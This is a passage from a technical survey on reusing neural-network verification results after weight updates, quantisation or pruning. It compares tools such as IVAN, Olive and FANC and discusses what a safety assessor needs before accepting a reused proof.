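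ReLU is the difficult step because each neuron in a pair can be in either phase. *ReluDiff* uses plain intervals here, which lose the connection to the inputs. *NeuroDiff* (2020) keeps more of that connection by bounding the difference with linear expressions. When the bounds are too loose, *ReluDiff* splits the input region, using the difference between the two networks' gradients to choose which input to split. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends differential verification to recurrent networks, which process sequences such as speech.

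A small difference does not show that either network is safe. If the old network makes a dangerous mistake, a nearly identical copy will probably make it too. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, object that these tools can't directly prove the robustness of the modified network. An engineer also needs the old proof's margin and must compare it with a bound on the same output quantity. For a classifier, this quantity is usually the gap between two scores, not either score alone.

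### Proving a whole range of weights at once

A robot that keeps learning while it works may update its network many times a minute, which leaves little time for verification. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, replace each weight with an interval and verify the resulting "interval neural network". If verification succeeds, the proof covers every network whose weights lie within the intervals. After an update, a program only needs to check that each weight is still in its interval.

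Suppose both output weights in the small network can move by up to r, so that y = a·h1 − b·h2 + 0.5, with a and b between 1 − r and 1 + r. When the second neuron is active, y = (a − b)·x1 + (a + b)·x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.5 − 2r for small r. When it is inactive, y is at least 0.5. So the property holds for every such network up to r = 0.25. This covers more updates than the theorem about the last layer, because both weights can move by 0.25 at the same time, an update of size 0.35, and the theorem only applies up to size 0.25.

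Wei and Liu tested the method on a network that predicts a person's movements from nine velocity values. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and its weights changed slightly at each of 100 time steps. They allowed an interval of five times the largest weight change in one step. The verifier divided the input region into 250 parts and took 11.55 seconds on average to check them from scratch. Reusing the old division reduced this to 3.90 seconds, and adding the interval network reduced it to 0.43 seconds, about 27 times as fast as checking from scratch.

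When only the last layer changed, the verifier could also store the abstract state just before that layer and start from there. With all three methods, the average time fell from 11.40 to 0.12 seconds. For an image classifier whose weights changed, the first two methods reduced the time from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

These times are for checks that left part of the input region unproved. On the movement task, the verifier proved the property for about 93% of randomly sampled inputs, with or without the interval network. The result for the other 7% was unknown, so proving the property for the whole region would still require further splitting. Building a new interval network also takes time. Wei and Liu build it in a parallel process, which shortens the wait after an update but still uses computing power.

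They also consider a fixed network whose input region moves, using the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can enlarge the distance between two inputs. For the small network this is 2, so a margin of 0.5 allows the region to grow by 0.25 in any direction. This limit is exact, because y falls to 0 at x1 = 1, x2 = −0.25. In 2020, Cheng and Yan had proposed a similar argument for growing regions.

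On the movement task, this check and the old division of the region cut the average time for a moving region from 11.23 to 1.44 seconds, without leaving more of the region unproved. Wei and Liu found that the Lipschitz check becomes less effective in deeper and wider networks, which have larger Lipschitz constants. They couldn't test it on a video that gradually darkened, because the check has to start from a successful proof and the classifier already violated the specification on some parts of the region.

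### Choosing the safe range before the update exists

Wei and Liu based the width of their intervals on the updates they expected. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead look for the largest provably safe set of weights, so that a developer can later fine-tune freely within it. They call such a set a locally invariant domain.

The set is usually a box, with one interval per weight. For each example in a data sample, the program propagates the weight intervals through the network to find the worst result any network in the box could give. Averaging these results gives a lower bound on accuracy for every network in the box. An optimiser then enlarges the box, with a penalty whenever the guaranteed accuracy falls below the requirement. The program checks the finished box separately, because the optimiser may stop at a box that is slightly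 too large.

A developer can then fine-tune the network with any data and algorithm. If a weight leaves its interval, the program moves it back to the nearest endpoint. When the network learns several tasks in turn, the developer can keep the weights inside the boxes for all the earlier tasks.

This guarantee covers average accuracy on a kind of data, not the network's behaviour on every input in a region. It also depends on a finite sample, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sampling error. For 99% confidence, the margin is 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 points with 10,000. To guarantee 90% accuracy with 1,000 examples, the box must keep at least 94.8% accuracy on the sample. The margin is valid only if the examples played no part in choosing the box.

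The largest box may not be the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the optimiser tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the weights needed for the next task almost fixed. The boxes that worked best for later learning appeared early in the optimisation. The program therefore saves several boxes as it runs, and the developer can use whichever is closest to the proposed update.

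In a deep network, the interval bounds also become looser at each layer, because uncertainty in an early weight passes through every later layer. The box can then allow almost no change in the early layers and much more in the last ones. In one experiment on photographs, the researchers trained a whole ResNet18 on the first task but changed only its final layer for the later tasks.

On handwritten digits, the method learned five pairs of digits in turn and was competitive with methods that give no guarantee. An earlier certified method, InterContiNet, often produced intervals too narrow to allow much learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using safe sets in the FDA's arrangement for planned updates. The accuracy guarantee would suit the performance criteria in an update plan, but a robustness requirement would also need a proof over input regions.

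### Re-proving templates on the compressed network

Eight-bit rounding and heavy pruning can move the weights much further than a precomputed box allows, and the compressed network then needs some new verification. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic built FANC, a tool that limits this work to the layers after a stored template and then uses the template for many queries about the same image.

FANC has four steps:

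1. On the original network, it builds a box template for each square block of pixels, letting only the pixels in that block change. It does this much as Fischer and colleagues do, but without their scaling step.
2. It runs the unchanged image through the compressed network as far as the template layer. It then widens each template to include a small box around the resulting point.
3. It tries to prove each widened template on the remaining layers of the compressed network, and drops those that fail.
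4. It propagates each query through the compressed network to the template layer and compares it with the surviving templates.

The second step is needed because compression changes the neurons' values. Suppose a template allows values from 1.0 to 1.4 for one neuron, but a single ordinary run of the compressed network on the image now gives 1.5. FANC then adds a small box of ±0.1 around this point, which widens the interval to [1.0, 1.6]. Ugare and colleagues found that queries usually fell outside the old templates for only a few neurons, so small changes were often enough.

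The third step keeps the method sound because FANC proves each template again with the compressed network's weights, so no part of the old proof has to hold for that network.

The small network shows how a template can fail even though the property still holds. The earlier template had h1 in [0.4, 1.6] and h2 in [0, 0.9], and its lowest output was 0. If compression changes the output formula to y = 0.9·h1 − 1.1·h2 + 0.5, the lowest output in the template becomes 0.36 − 0.99 + 0.5 = −0.13, and the proof fails. But no real input produces that combination of hidden values, and the lowest output of the new network is 0.3.

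Shrinking the interval for h2 to [0, 0.78] would restore the proof, because the lowest output would then be 0.36 − 0.858 + 0.5 = 0.002. The smaller template would still cover the earlier query with x1 between 0 and 1 and x2 = 0.5. FANC avoids repeated proof attempts by only widening templates and dropping any that fail, so it doesn't make this kind of repair. If an image has several templates, the others may still work.

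### How much time FANC saves

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four image classifiers, all trained with certified patch defence. The baseline was DeepZ, the zonotope verifier from the first section, running from scratch on each compressed network. The table gives the speedups for 2×2 patches on 25 images. Only the last column of speedups includes the time spent building the templates and verifying the original network.

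| Network | Neurons | 16-bit float | 16-bit integer | 8-bit integer | Queries matched, 8-bit | Total speedup, original and 8-bit networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1,400 | 2.25 | 2.24 | 2.63 | 91% | 1.91 |
| Digits, convolutional | 2,456 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.34 | 68% | 1.22 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 1,400 | 1.64 | 1.47 | 1.13 | 54% | 1.10 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 8,960 | 1.41 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 46% | 1.15 |

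Across all types of image change, the median speedup for quantised networks was 1.55. The largest, 4.13, was for brightness changes on the fully connected digit network with 16-bit floating-point weights. The smallest was for three changed pixels on the fully connected photograph network with 8-bit weights, where FANC and the baseline both took 70.31 seconds. FANC was slightly slower there when the time to build the templates was included.

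Much of this saving comes from sharing one template between hundreds of queries, which a team could also do by building new templates on the compressed network. On the fully connected digit network with 16-bit floating-point weights, the baseline took 30.7 seconds for the patch queries and FANC took 13.7. Building FANC's templates took another 11.2 seconds. With new templates, the total would therefore have been about 25 seconds, only 1.2 times faster than the baseline, so carrying the templates over made a large difference.

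Fischer and colleagues built a single template in about 3% of the original running time and achieved a speedup of 1.83 on a digit network of the same size. A team could do this separately for each compressed network without transferring anything. FANC's speedup of 2.25 is better, though perhaps not by much. Ugare and colleagues found that verification with FANC's templates was on average 1.04 to 1.27 times as fast as with a single template per image. Both kinds of template came from the original network, however, so the test does not show whether transferred templates are better than ones built for each compressed network. The speedups of 1.83 and 2.25 are also hard to compare because Fischer and colleagues' ordinary verifier took about 3 milliseconds per query, compared with 42 in the FANC test.

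Transferring the templates without widening them gave an overall speedup of 1.26, compared with 1.5 with widening. Even so, only 75% of the widened templates were valid on the fully connected digit network with 16-bit floating-point weights. The invalid templates probably became too large when FANC turned the zonotopes into boxes or widened them. Compression can hardly explain them, because this network's neuron values differed from the original's by less than one part in a million. The scaling step that Fischer and colleagues use might make some of the invalid templates valid.

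The pruning experiments show how far a network can change before its old templates stop speeding up verification. Ugare and colleagues removed the smallest weights in steps of 10% and verified each version against patches. On the fully connected digit network, FANC was about 2.8 times as fast as the baseline with up to 60% of the weights removed. At 70% the speedup fell to 1.09, and at 80% FANC was slightly slower than the baseline. The speedup declined more gradually on the fully connected photograph network, from 1.87 without pruning to 1.16 at 90%.

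Before using FANC, an engineer can estimate how similar two versions of a network are by running some images through both. Ugare and colleagues take the largest difference between the two networks' neuron values at each layer, divide it by the largest value in the original, and record the highest result across all images and layers. On the fully connected digit network, this figure rose from 0.10 at 60% pruning to 0.16 at 70%, as the speedup disappeared. The same cutoff doesn't work for every network, since the convolutional digit network still had a speedup of 1.36 with a figure of 0.27.

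If the only property to verify is robustness to small changes in every pixel, each image needs only one query and FANC saves no time overall. The tests also exclude networks with ordinary training, because DeepZ could prove little about them even before compression. Das and colleagues later also tested templates on such networks, but only for reuse between queries on the same network.

In the 8-bit tests, the networks stored their weights as integers but converted them back to floating-point numbers for the calculations. The proofs do not cover processors that also calculate with integers, because those round at additional points.

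### Larger networks and probabilistic guarantees

Bound propagation becomes too imprecise or too slow on many large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids bound propagation by replacing the classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common class. If one class is common enough, a theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of the input.

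If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network assigns the same class to at least a share p of noisy copies, the guaranteed distance is σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, this is about 0.64. Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the method estimates p from a sample. This gives the guarantee a small probability of being wrong, and the user chooses that probability in advance.

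After compression, the old guarantee may no longer hold, and estimating p again can take many runs of the network. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) reuses the original classifier's guarantee to certify the compressed one with far fewer runs.

This is possible because the two networks can be compared on the same noisy copies. If the original returns the class on at least 90% of copies and the compressed network disagrees with it on at most 0.7%, the compressed network must return the class on at least 89.3%. Establishing such a low rate of disagreement takes relatively few copies. With 1,000 copies and no disagreements, one can be 99.9% confident that the true rate is below 0.7%, which gives a guaranteed distance of 0.62. If one instead estimated p from scratch and saw the class on 900 of 1,000 copies, the lower bound at the same confidence would be only about 87%, which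 gives a distance of 0.56. The reused guarantee combines the error probabilities of two estimates, so its total chance of being wrong is higher unless each estimate is made stricter.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reports speedups of up to 4.1x on quantised and pruned networks, compared with certifying the changed network from scratch. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the deployed system has to run the compressed network on many noisy copies of each input. This could cancel out the time saved by compression.

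## Restarting the search for a changed network from the old search tree

When a network's weights change, most of the bounds in its old search tree are no longer valid, but the old splits can still guide the new search. A complete verifier can start with the cases at the old leaves, compute a new bound for each on the changed network, and split further only where these bounds are too loose.

A template or a conflict is a proved statement, and a verifier that relies on one after it has become false can report a false proof. A split only divides up the work, so a bad one wastes time but doesn't make the result wrong.

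### Why the verifier can trust the old splits

The small network from the first section computes h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and outputs y = h1 − h2 + 0.5. The old proof of y ≥ 0 split on the second neuron, so its tree has a root and two leaves. Suppose compression changes the output to y = 0.9·h1 − 1.1·h2 + 0.5.

If the second neuron is active, the new output is 0.9·(x1 + x2) − 1.1·(x1 − x2) + 0.5 = −0.2·x1 + 2·x2 + 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If it is inactive, the output is 0.9·(x1 + x2) + 0.5, which is at least 0.5. Two bound computations therefore prove the property. Restarting from the leaves saves the computation at the root, where a fresh run would get a lower bound of −0.05 with either zonotopes or DeepPoly and would have to split into the same two cases.

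Starting from the same tree, the verifier also detects an unsafe update, such as the earlier change of the weight on h2 to −1.6. It reports the violation in the active case, even though the tree came from a successful proof.

Both results are sound because any input makes the second neuron either active or inactive, whatever the weights are, so the two leaves cover every input. A change in the first layer may move some inputs from one leaf to the other, but it can't leave any out. Ugare and colleagues prove this for trees of any size by induction, since each split replaces one case with two that together cover it. If the verifier computes sound bounds on the new network and proves the property on every leaf, the property holds.

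A search that timed out or found a violation can still supply the old tree, as long as the verifier kept the cases it had not settled. A finished proof is especially useful, because its splits were enough to settle every case on a similar network.

### How IVAN improves the old tree

As with the saved leaves in FaVeX, restarting from an unchanged tree can save slightly less than half of the bound computations.

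To save more, the final tree has to be smaller than the old one. IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, therefore looks for splits in the old tree that barely raised the lower bound. It scores each split by the smaller of the two increases in the bound from the original case to its subcases. For example, if a case has a bound of −7 and its two subcases have bounds of −6.8 and −2, the score is 0.2. The second subcase's bound rose by 5, but the first subcase is almost as hard as the original case, and the verifier still has to settle it.

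IVAN uses the scores in two ways. To choose new splits, it averages each neuron's scores over all the places where the old search split on that neuron. It then combines the average with the verifier's usual estimate of how useful the split will be:

new score = α · usual estimate + (1 − α) · (average old score − θ)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the usual estimate. The threshold θ separates good splits from poor ones, so a neuron whose old splits scored below θ moves down the ranking.

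IVAN also removes poor splits from the old tree before restarting. If a split scored θ or less, IVAN deletes it and keeps the part of the tree below the subcase whose bound changed least, which in the example is the one at −6.8. It discards the part below the other subcase. The kept subcase was nearly as hard as the undivided case, so the splits that settled it will probably work for the undivided case too.

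Every split left in the pruned tree has a branch for each phase, so the leaves still cover all inputs. If IVAN has removed a split needed to verify the new network, the verifier has to split again.

Ugare and colleagues compare these steps on their example with four ReLU neurons:

| Method | Starting point | New splits | Bounds computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh run | Root | 4 | 9 |
| Old tree, unchanged | 5 old leaves | 0 | 5 |
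| New ranking of neurons only | Root | 2 | 5 |
| Pruned tree and new ranking | 3 leaves | 0 | 3 |

The poor split in this example was at the root. Removing it merged the two halves of the tree and reduced the number of leaves from five to three.

### Speedups on quantised image classifiers

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on five image classifiers after rounding the classifiers' weights to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. The queries were about robustness to small changes in every pixel. The baseline verifier started without an old tree, solved a linear program for each case, and ran on a 64-core processor. In the table, a value below 1 means the method was slower than this baseline.

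| Network | Neurons | Integer weights | Old tree only | New ranking only | Full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 16-bit | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| | | 8-bit | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 16-bit | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| | | 8-bit | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 4,852 | 16-bit | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| | | 8-bit | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
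| Photographs, wide | 6,244 | 16-bit | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
| | | 8-bit | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deep | 6,756 | 16-bit | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| | | 8-bit | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these classifiers, although the ten figures for the full method have a geometric mean of 2.2. Rounding to 16 bits changes the weights less than rounding to 8 bits, and it gave larger speedups, with a geometric mean of 2.9 compared with 1.6. The full method solved 13 queries on which the baseline timed out, and it never timed out on a query that the baseline solved.

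The new ranking helped more than the old tree in nine of the ten comparisons. Much of IVAN's benefit therefore comes from learning which neurons are worth splitting, and a verifier could use that information even if it started again from the root.

On the wide photograph network with 8-bit weights, restarting from the unchanged old tree took a third longer than a fresh run. A restart can be slower because the final tree is never smaller than the starting tree. If the old tree has 100 leaves, but a fresh search on the new network would finish after 61 nodes, the restarted search computes 100 bounds instead of 61. The full method gave a speedup of 1.53 on the same network, though the new ranking alone did slightly better.

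Ugare and colleagues used an automatic tuning program to choose α and θ. The choice mattered most for the new ranking, which gave no speedup on the fully connected digit network with θ = 0. The full method was less sensitive to the choice and, with θ = 0, still ran about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline.

They also tried starting an integer programming solver, Gurobi, from a solution for the old network. This made little difference to the running time.

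### A few hard queries account for most of the savings

IVAN's largest speedup was 43 times, on a single query for the fully connected digit network with 16-bit weights. The baseline took 75.54 seconds and IVAN took 1.73. Pruning had reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28, and the verifier had to bound only the 14 leaves.

That query strongly affects the result for the whole network. The baseline took about 179 seconds for all the queries it solved, and IVAN took about 41, a speedup of about 4.4. Without that query, the speedup would be about 2.7.

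On this network, 83 of the 100 queries had speedups below 1.2, and some took slightly longer because IVAN has to store the tree. These queries hardly affected the total time, since IVAN needed only 16.27 seconds for all 83. Across the ten comparisons, the baseline solved about 660 queries, but only 64 of them had an original tree with more than five nodes. One photograph network had only one such query for each type of rounding, so the speedups for that network are weak evidence.

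These times also exclude the verification of the original network. If that took about as long as the baseline did on the 16-bit version, verifying both networks with IVAN would take around 220 seconds, compared with 179 seconds for verifying only the 16-bit version from scratch. A team that will deploy only the compressed network would therefore lose time by verifying the original just to obtain a search tree. IVAN saves time if the team needs both proofs or expects to verify several later versions.

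Several updates in a row might also be a problem because, without pruning, each restart can only enlarge the tree, so splits that were useful for one version would stay in every later one. Ugare and colleagues tested only one change at a time.

### ACAS Xu and splits on the inputs

For the ACAS Xu networks, IVAN stores splits of the input ranges in the same kind of tree. Its baseline was RefineZono, a verifier that combines zonotopes with input splitting.

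Ugare and colleagues report a geometric mean speedup of 3.8 for ACAS Xu. In total running time, the speedup was 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights. Hard queries, on which IVAN saves the most time, count for more in total running time than in an average that treats all queries equally.

With 16-bit weights, the baseline's trees had 285 nodes on average. The queries that needed more than five nodes took 305 seconds in total with the baseline and 32 seconds with IVAN, a saving of less than five minutes.

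### Checking the most suspicious cases first

If an update breaks a property, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a real counterexample. IVAN does not predict which old leaf is most likely to contain one. *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this prediction in a tool called Olive.

Their measure, counterexample potentiality, uses two facts about each case in the old tree:

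- **Depth.** A deeper case has more neurons with a fixed phase, so the verifier approximates less of the network. If it then finds an apparent counterexample, this is more likely to be a real one.
- **Old bound.** A lower bound on the old network suggests that the case came closer to violating the property.

One case has a higher potentiality than another if it is at least as deep, its old bound is at least as low, and it is either strictly deeper or has a strictly lower bound. This leaves some pairs unranked, for example when one case is deeper but the other has the lower bound. Olive's greedy version resolves these by choosing the deeper case and using the bound only to break ties.

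In one of the paper's examples, the old tree has four leaves of equal depth, with bounds of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. All four passed on the old network, but the changed network violates the property. The greedy version starts with the leaf at 0.5 and finds the violation after one bound computation, compared with three for IVAN and six for a fresh run.

The old bounds can also mislead the search. In another example, the greedy version keeps splitting the leaf that looked most suspicious, while a neighbouring leaf contains an easier counterexample. Olive's balanced version avoids this by trying the promising leaves most often but sometimes trying those it has rarely visited. It finds the violation after four bound computations, compared with six for the greedy version.

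The order makes little difference if the property holds, because the verifier then has to settle every leaf anyway.

### Olive compared with IVAN

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 queries and 15 modified networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. They adjusted the size of each input region so that verifying the original network produced a fairly large tree, usually of 100 to 500 nodes. The results therefore don't cover the easy queries where an old tree helps little. The table gives the average speedup for six of the 15 networks, compared with a fresh run of a basic branch-and-bound verifier.

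| Network | Change | IVAN | Olive, greedy | Olive, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 8-bit integers | 3.59 | 3.28 | 2.51 |
| Digits, 2 layers | 12% of weights removed | 2.31 | 34.89 | 35.98 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 12% of weights removed | 2.92 | 14.74 | 14.99 |
| Photographs, base | 1% of weights removed | 1.79 | 2.37 | 2.33 |
| Photographs, deep | 1% of weights removed | 1.92 | 3.14 | 3.18 |
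| Photographs, wide | 1% of weights removed | 1.74 | 7.51 | 7.34 |

Both versions of Olive had higher average speedups than IVAN on 14 of the 15 networks. The advantage came almost entirely from queries where the property failed. Where it held, Olive and IVAN took about the same time. Olive's ordering could therefore help a team that wants to find out quickly whether an update has broken a property, but it would do little for a team that expects its updates to preserve nearly all properties.

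Olive does less well on the number of queries solved. Across the 15 networks, IVAN solved 105 queries that the basic verifier could not finish in time, while Olive's greedy version solved 78 and its balanced version solved 85. Olive's very high average speedups may therefore come from a limited number of violations that it found almost immediately. The published results also seem to contain an error, since the figures for IVAN and both versions of Olive are identical on two different photograph networks with 3% of the weights removed. Leaving out either network would not change the overall pattern.

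Some of Olive's gain may not depend on the old tree. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a search that starts from scratch, using the bounds it computes along the way, and reports speedups of up to 15.2 times on digits and 24.7 times on photographs. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) uses a different rule for balancing promising and neglected cases, and reports speedups of up to 25 and 80 times. These are the largest speedups, not averages, so they can't be compared directly with Olive's. The Olive experiments did not include a fresh search with the same ordering, which would have shown how much the old tree contributes.

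### When the old tree slows the verifier down

Both groups also tested how much a network can change before its old tree stops being useful. Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight and ran 100 queries for each network and size of change. The table shows IVAN's average speedup.

| Network | 2% change | 5% change | 10% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
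| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

IVAN was faster than a fresh run on all five networks with changes of 2%, but slower on four of them with changes of 10%. Ugare and colleagues explain that at 10% the old and new networks need different trees, so IVAN starts with unsuitable splits. They consider even the 2% test harsher than ordinary quantisation, pruning or fine-tuning, which often affect some layers more than others.

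Pruning can make a restarted search much slower than a fresh one. Zhang and colleagues tested IVAN on two networks trained on photographs. With 3% of the weights removed, it was still 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as a fresh search. With 7% removed, its speedup fell to 0.07 on one network and 0.13 on the other. With 12% removed, it fell to 0.02 and 0.03, and a speedup of 0.02 means the restarted search took 50 times as long as a fresh one. Both versions of Olive slowed down by the same amount.

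One possible explanation is that heavy pruning made many queries easy, either because the new network clearly failed or because its bounds became tighter. A fresh search might then finish at the root, while a restarted search first has to work through a hundred or more old leaves. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the tree sizes for these runs.

The percentage of weights removed is not a reliable warning sign by itself. With 12% removed, IVAN was still more than twice as fast as a fresh run on both digit networks. Zhang and colleagues leave how to measure similarity to future work. An engineer could try the measure from the FANC experiments, which compares the two networks' neuron values on sample images, but neither group tested it on search trees.

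Two precautions would limit the losses. The verifier could bound the root of the new query before using the old tree, which takes one extra computation and settles the queries that need no splits. It could also run a fresh search alongside the restarted one and stop when either finishes. If both get equal computing time, the query takes at most about twice as long as the faster search would alone. This would reduce a 50-fold slowdown to about twofold, but it would also halve the speedup when the old tree helps.

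### Changes to the architecture

IVAN and Olive both require the old and new networks to have the same number of layers and the same number of neurons in each layer. Setting weights to zero leaves these numbers unchanged, but removing whole neurons doesn't, and a stored split may then refer to a neuron that no longer exists.

Adding or removing neurons is mostly a practical obstacle to reusing the tree. If a developer removes a neuron, the verifier can delete its splits from the tree, just as IVAN deletes poor ones, and the remaining leaves still cover every input. If a developer adds a neuron, the old leaves don't restrict its phase. In both cases the verifier could restart soundly, as long as it computes all the bounds on the new network.

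The old splits are much less certain to help after larger changes to the network. Adding a layer can change what the later neurons respond to, and retraining from random weights can give every neuron a different role even if the architecture stays the same. A split on neuron 12 in the second layer might then be no better than a random choice. Ugare and colleagues do not test such changes, and their speedups all come from networks that remain close to the original.

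Input splits are easier to transfer. A split such as "intruder's speed below 600 feet per second" means the same thing for any network that takes the same inputs, however many neurons it has. A verifier could therefore reuse a tree of input splits from one ACAS Xu network on a smaller replacement without translating it. The replacement might still need different splits if it is sensitive to different inputs.

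### Does it help a verifier that runs on a graphics processor?

Neither IVAN nor Olive has been shown to outperform a leading verifier running on a graphics processor (GPU). Zhang and colleagues compared Olive with α,β-CROWN, which was between 0.98 and 2.28 times as fast as the basic verifier and usually slower than IVAN and Olive. But they used a cloud machine with 60 virtual processor cores and list no GPU. α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs, so the comparison doesn't show how it would perform in normal use.

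The difference in hardware matters because IVAN and Olive save time by doing fewer bound computations. In IVAN's best case, the baseline took roughly 0.2 seconds per linear program, so avoiding several hundred of them saved over a minute. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a GPU. A tree with 345 nodes would use only a small part of that capacity.

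An old tree could still reduce the number of rounds. A tree with 345 nodes has 173 leaves and must be at least eight levels deep, so a fresh search that splits every open case in each round needs at least nine rounds. A restarted search could bound all 173 leaves in one round. But rounds with so few cases are short, so the time saved might be small compared with the several seconds α,β-CROWN takes to start.

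For very large trees, the GPU is full in most rounds, so runtime again depends on the number of bound computations. If a tree has a million leaves and the GPU handles 20,000 cases at a time, a fresh search needs about 100 batches and restarting from the unchanged leaves needs about 50. Pruning the tree well could save more, but nobody has published results for IVAN on trees of this size.

Better verifiers also leave less of the search tree to reuse. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN's Clip-and-Verify method greatly reduces the number of cases on hard problems and works with both input and neuron splits. When α,β-CROWN sends a smaller network to its integer programming solver, there may be no tree for IVAN to store.

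The closest available test on a GPU is FaVeX, which De Palma and colleagues designed to reuse old leaves in a way modelled on IVAN. The results were mixed, with a clear gain only on the small network. They may not carry over to updated networks, because FaVeX keeps the weights fixed.

A group at POSTECH, a South Korean university, is trying to bring reuse to leading branch-and-bound verifiers with few changes to their code. *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* describes a database of rules such as "if these two neurons have these phases, a third cannot be active". The verifier would extract these rules from cases it has already eliminated and use them to skip cases in later searches. Unlike a stored split, a rule is a statement proved for the old weights, so the verifier would have to confirm it on a changed network before using it to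 skip cases. In October 2025, the group was still working on an efficient way to shorten the rules and had not published any running times.

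## What an assessor needs before accepting a reused proof

A safety assessor who receives a proof from a fresh run needs to know that the verifier is sound and that the developer gave it the right network and specification. If the verifier reused earlier work, the assessor also needs to know that the earlier result was correct and still applies to the new query. The evidence needed to show this depends on what the verifier reused.

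### What must stay the same

| Reused item | Must be the same as before | May change | The verifier must compute again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template at layer k | All weights and biases after layer k; the output condition, or a looser one | The input region; the layers up to k | The query's abstract state at layer k, and whether it fits |
| Conflict | All weights and biases | The allowed inputs and forbidden outputs, if both sets stay the same or shrink | Nothing, once it has confirmed these conditions |
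| Proof with a margin, under the last-layer theorem | All earlier layers, the last layer's biases and the specification | The last layer's weights, up to the limit | The size of the update |
| Proof for a range of weights | The architecture and the specification | Any weight, within its interval | Whether each weight is still in its interval |
| Template moved to a compressed network | The output condition, or a looser one | All weights | The template's proof, then each query's abstract state |
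| Search tree | Which neuron or input each split refers to | Weights, input region and output condition | The bound for every leaf |

The size of an update is a poor guide to which results remain valid. Retraining only the last layer invalidates every template, because every template's proof uses that layer, while retraining only the first layer invalidates none.

A developer could guard against mix-ups by storing each result with a cryptographic hash of the weights it depends on, a short value that changes if those weights change. A template's hash should cover only the layers after the template, since hashing the whole network would also cause templates that are still valid to be rejected. For conflicts, the verifier should compare the old and new specifications itself rather than rely on the calling program to supply the right queries. If both input regions are boxes, this takes two comparisons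 per input.

Saving a result can also change it by rounding its numbers. The first template for the small network allowed h2 to reach 0.9, and its lowest output was exactly 0. If a program rounds 0.9 up when it writes the file, the template will include points that nobody has proved safe. The program must therefore round a template's limits inwards and the limits of each query's abstract state outwards.

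A newer version of the verifier can use an old template if both versions number the layers the same way and both treat the values as coming from the same side of the ReLU, either before or after it. But if the newer version fixes a soundness bug, everything the old version proved is in doubt. Each stored result therefore needs a record of the tool version and settings that produced it.

A correct proof can be about the wrong network. *TorchLean* (2026) gives the example of a robustness certificate for a network exported with the wrong padding convention, which determines how a convolutional layer treats the edges of an image. The certificate is valid, but it covers a different computation from the one the engineers intended. To address this, *TorchLean* uses a single definition of the network, written in the theorem prover Lean 4, to run the network, verify it and check certificates from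 other tools.

### How far one error spreads

On the seven-layer digit classifier, one template at layer 2 matched about 624 of the 729 patch queries for an average image. If the template's proof is wrong, none of those 624 queries has a valid proof. Many of the properties may still be true, but the assessor can't tell which. If each query were proved separately, a rounding error would normally affect only one, although a programming error could affect them all.

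A false conflict can hide any violation with the neuron phases it specifies, in every query that inherits the conflict. Short conflicts save the most time, but they can also hide the most violations if they are false, because they exclude more phase combinations. A conflict over two neurons excludes a quarter of all combinations, while one over ten excludes about a thousandth.

A badly chosen search tree only wastes time. The one dangerous fault is a missing leaf, which would leave some inputs unchecked. A short program can rule this out by confirming that every split in the tree has both branches.

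### Verifiers do return wrong answers

In their paper on PICID, Isac and colleagues cite the 2024 and 2025 reports on VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, as evidence that even leading verifiers occasionally return incorrect results. PICID itself also returned an incorrect result once.

The competition can't detect every such error, because the organisers generally don't know the correct answers in advance. According to Kaulen and colleagues, when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. If the other tools also report a proof or run out of time, the error goes unnoticed.

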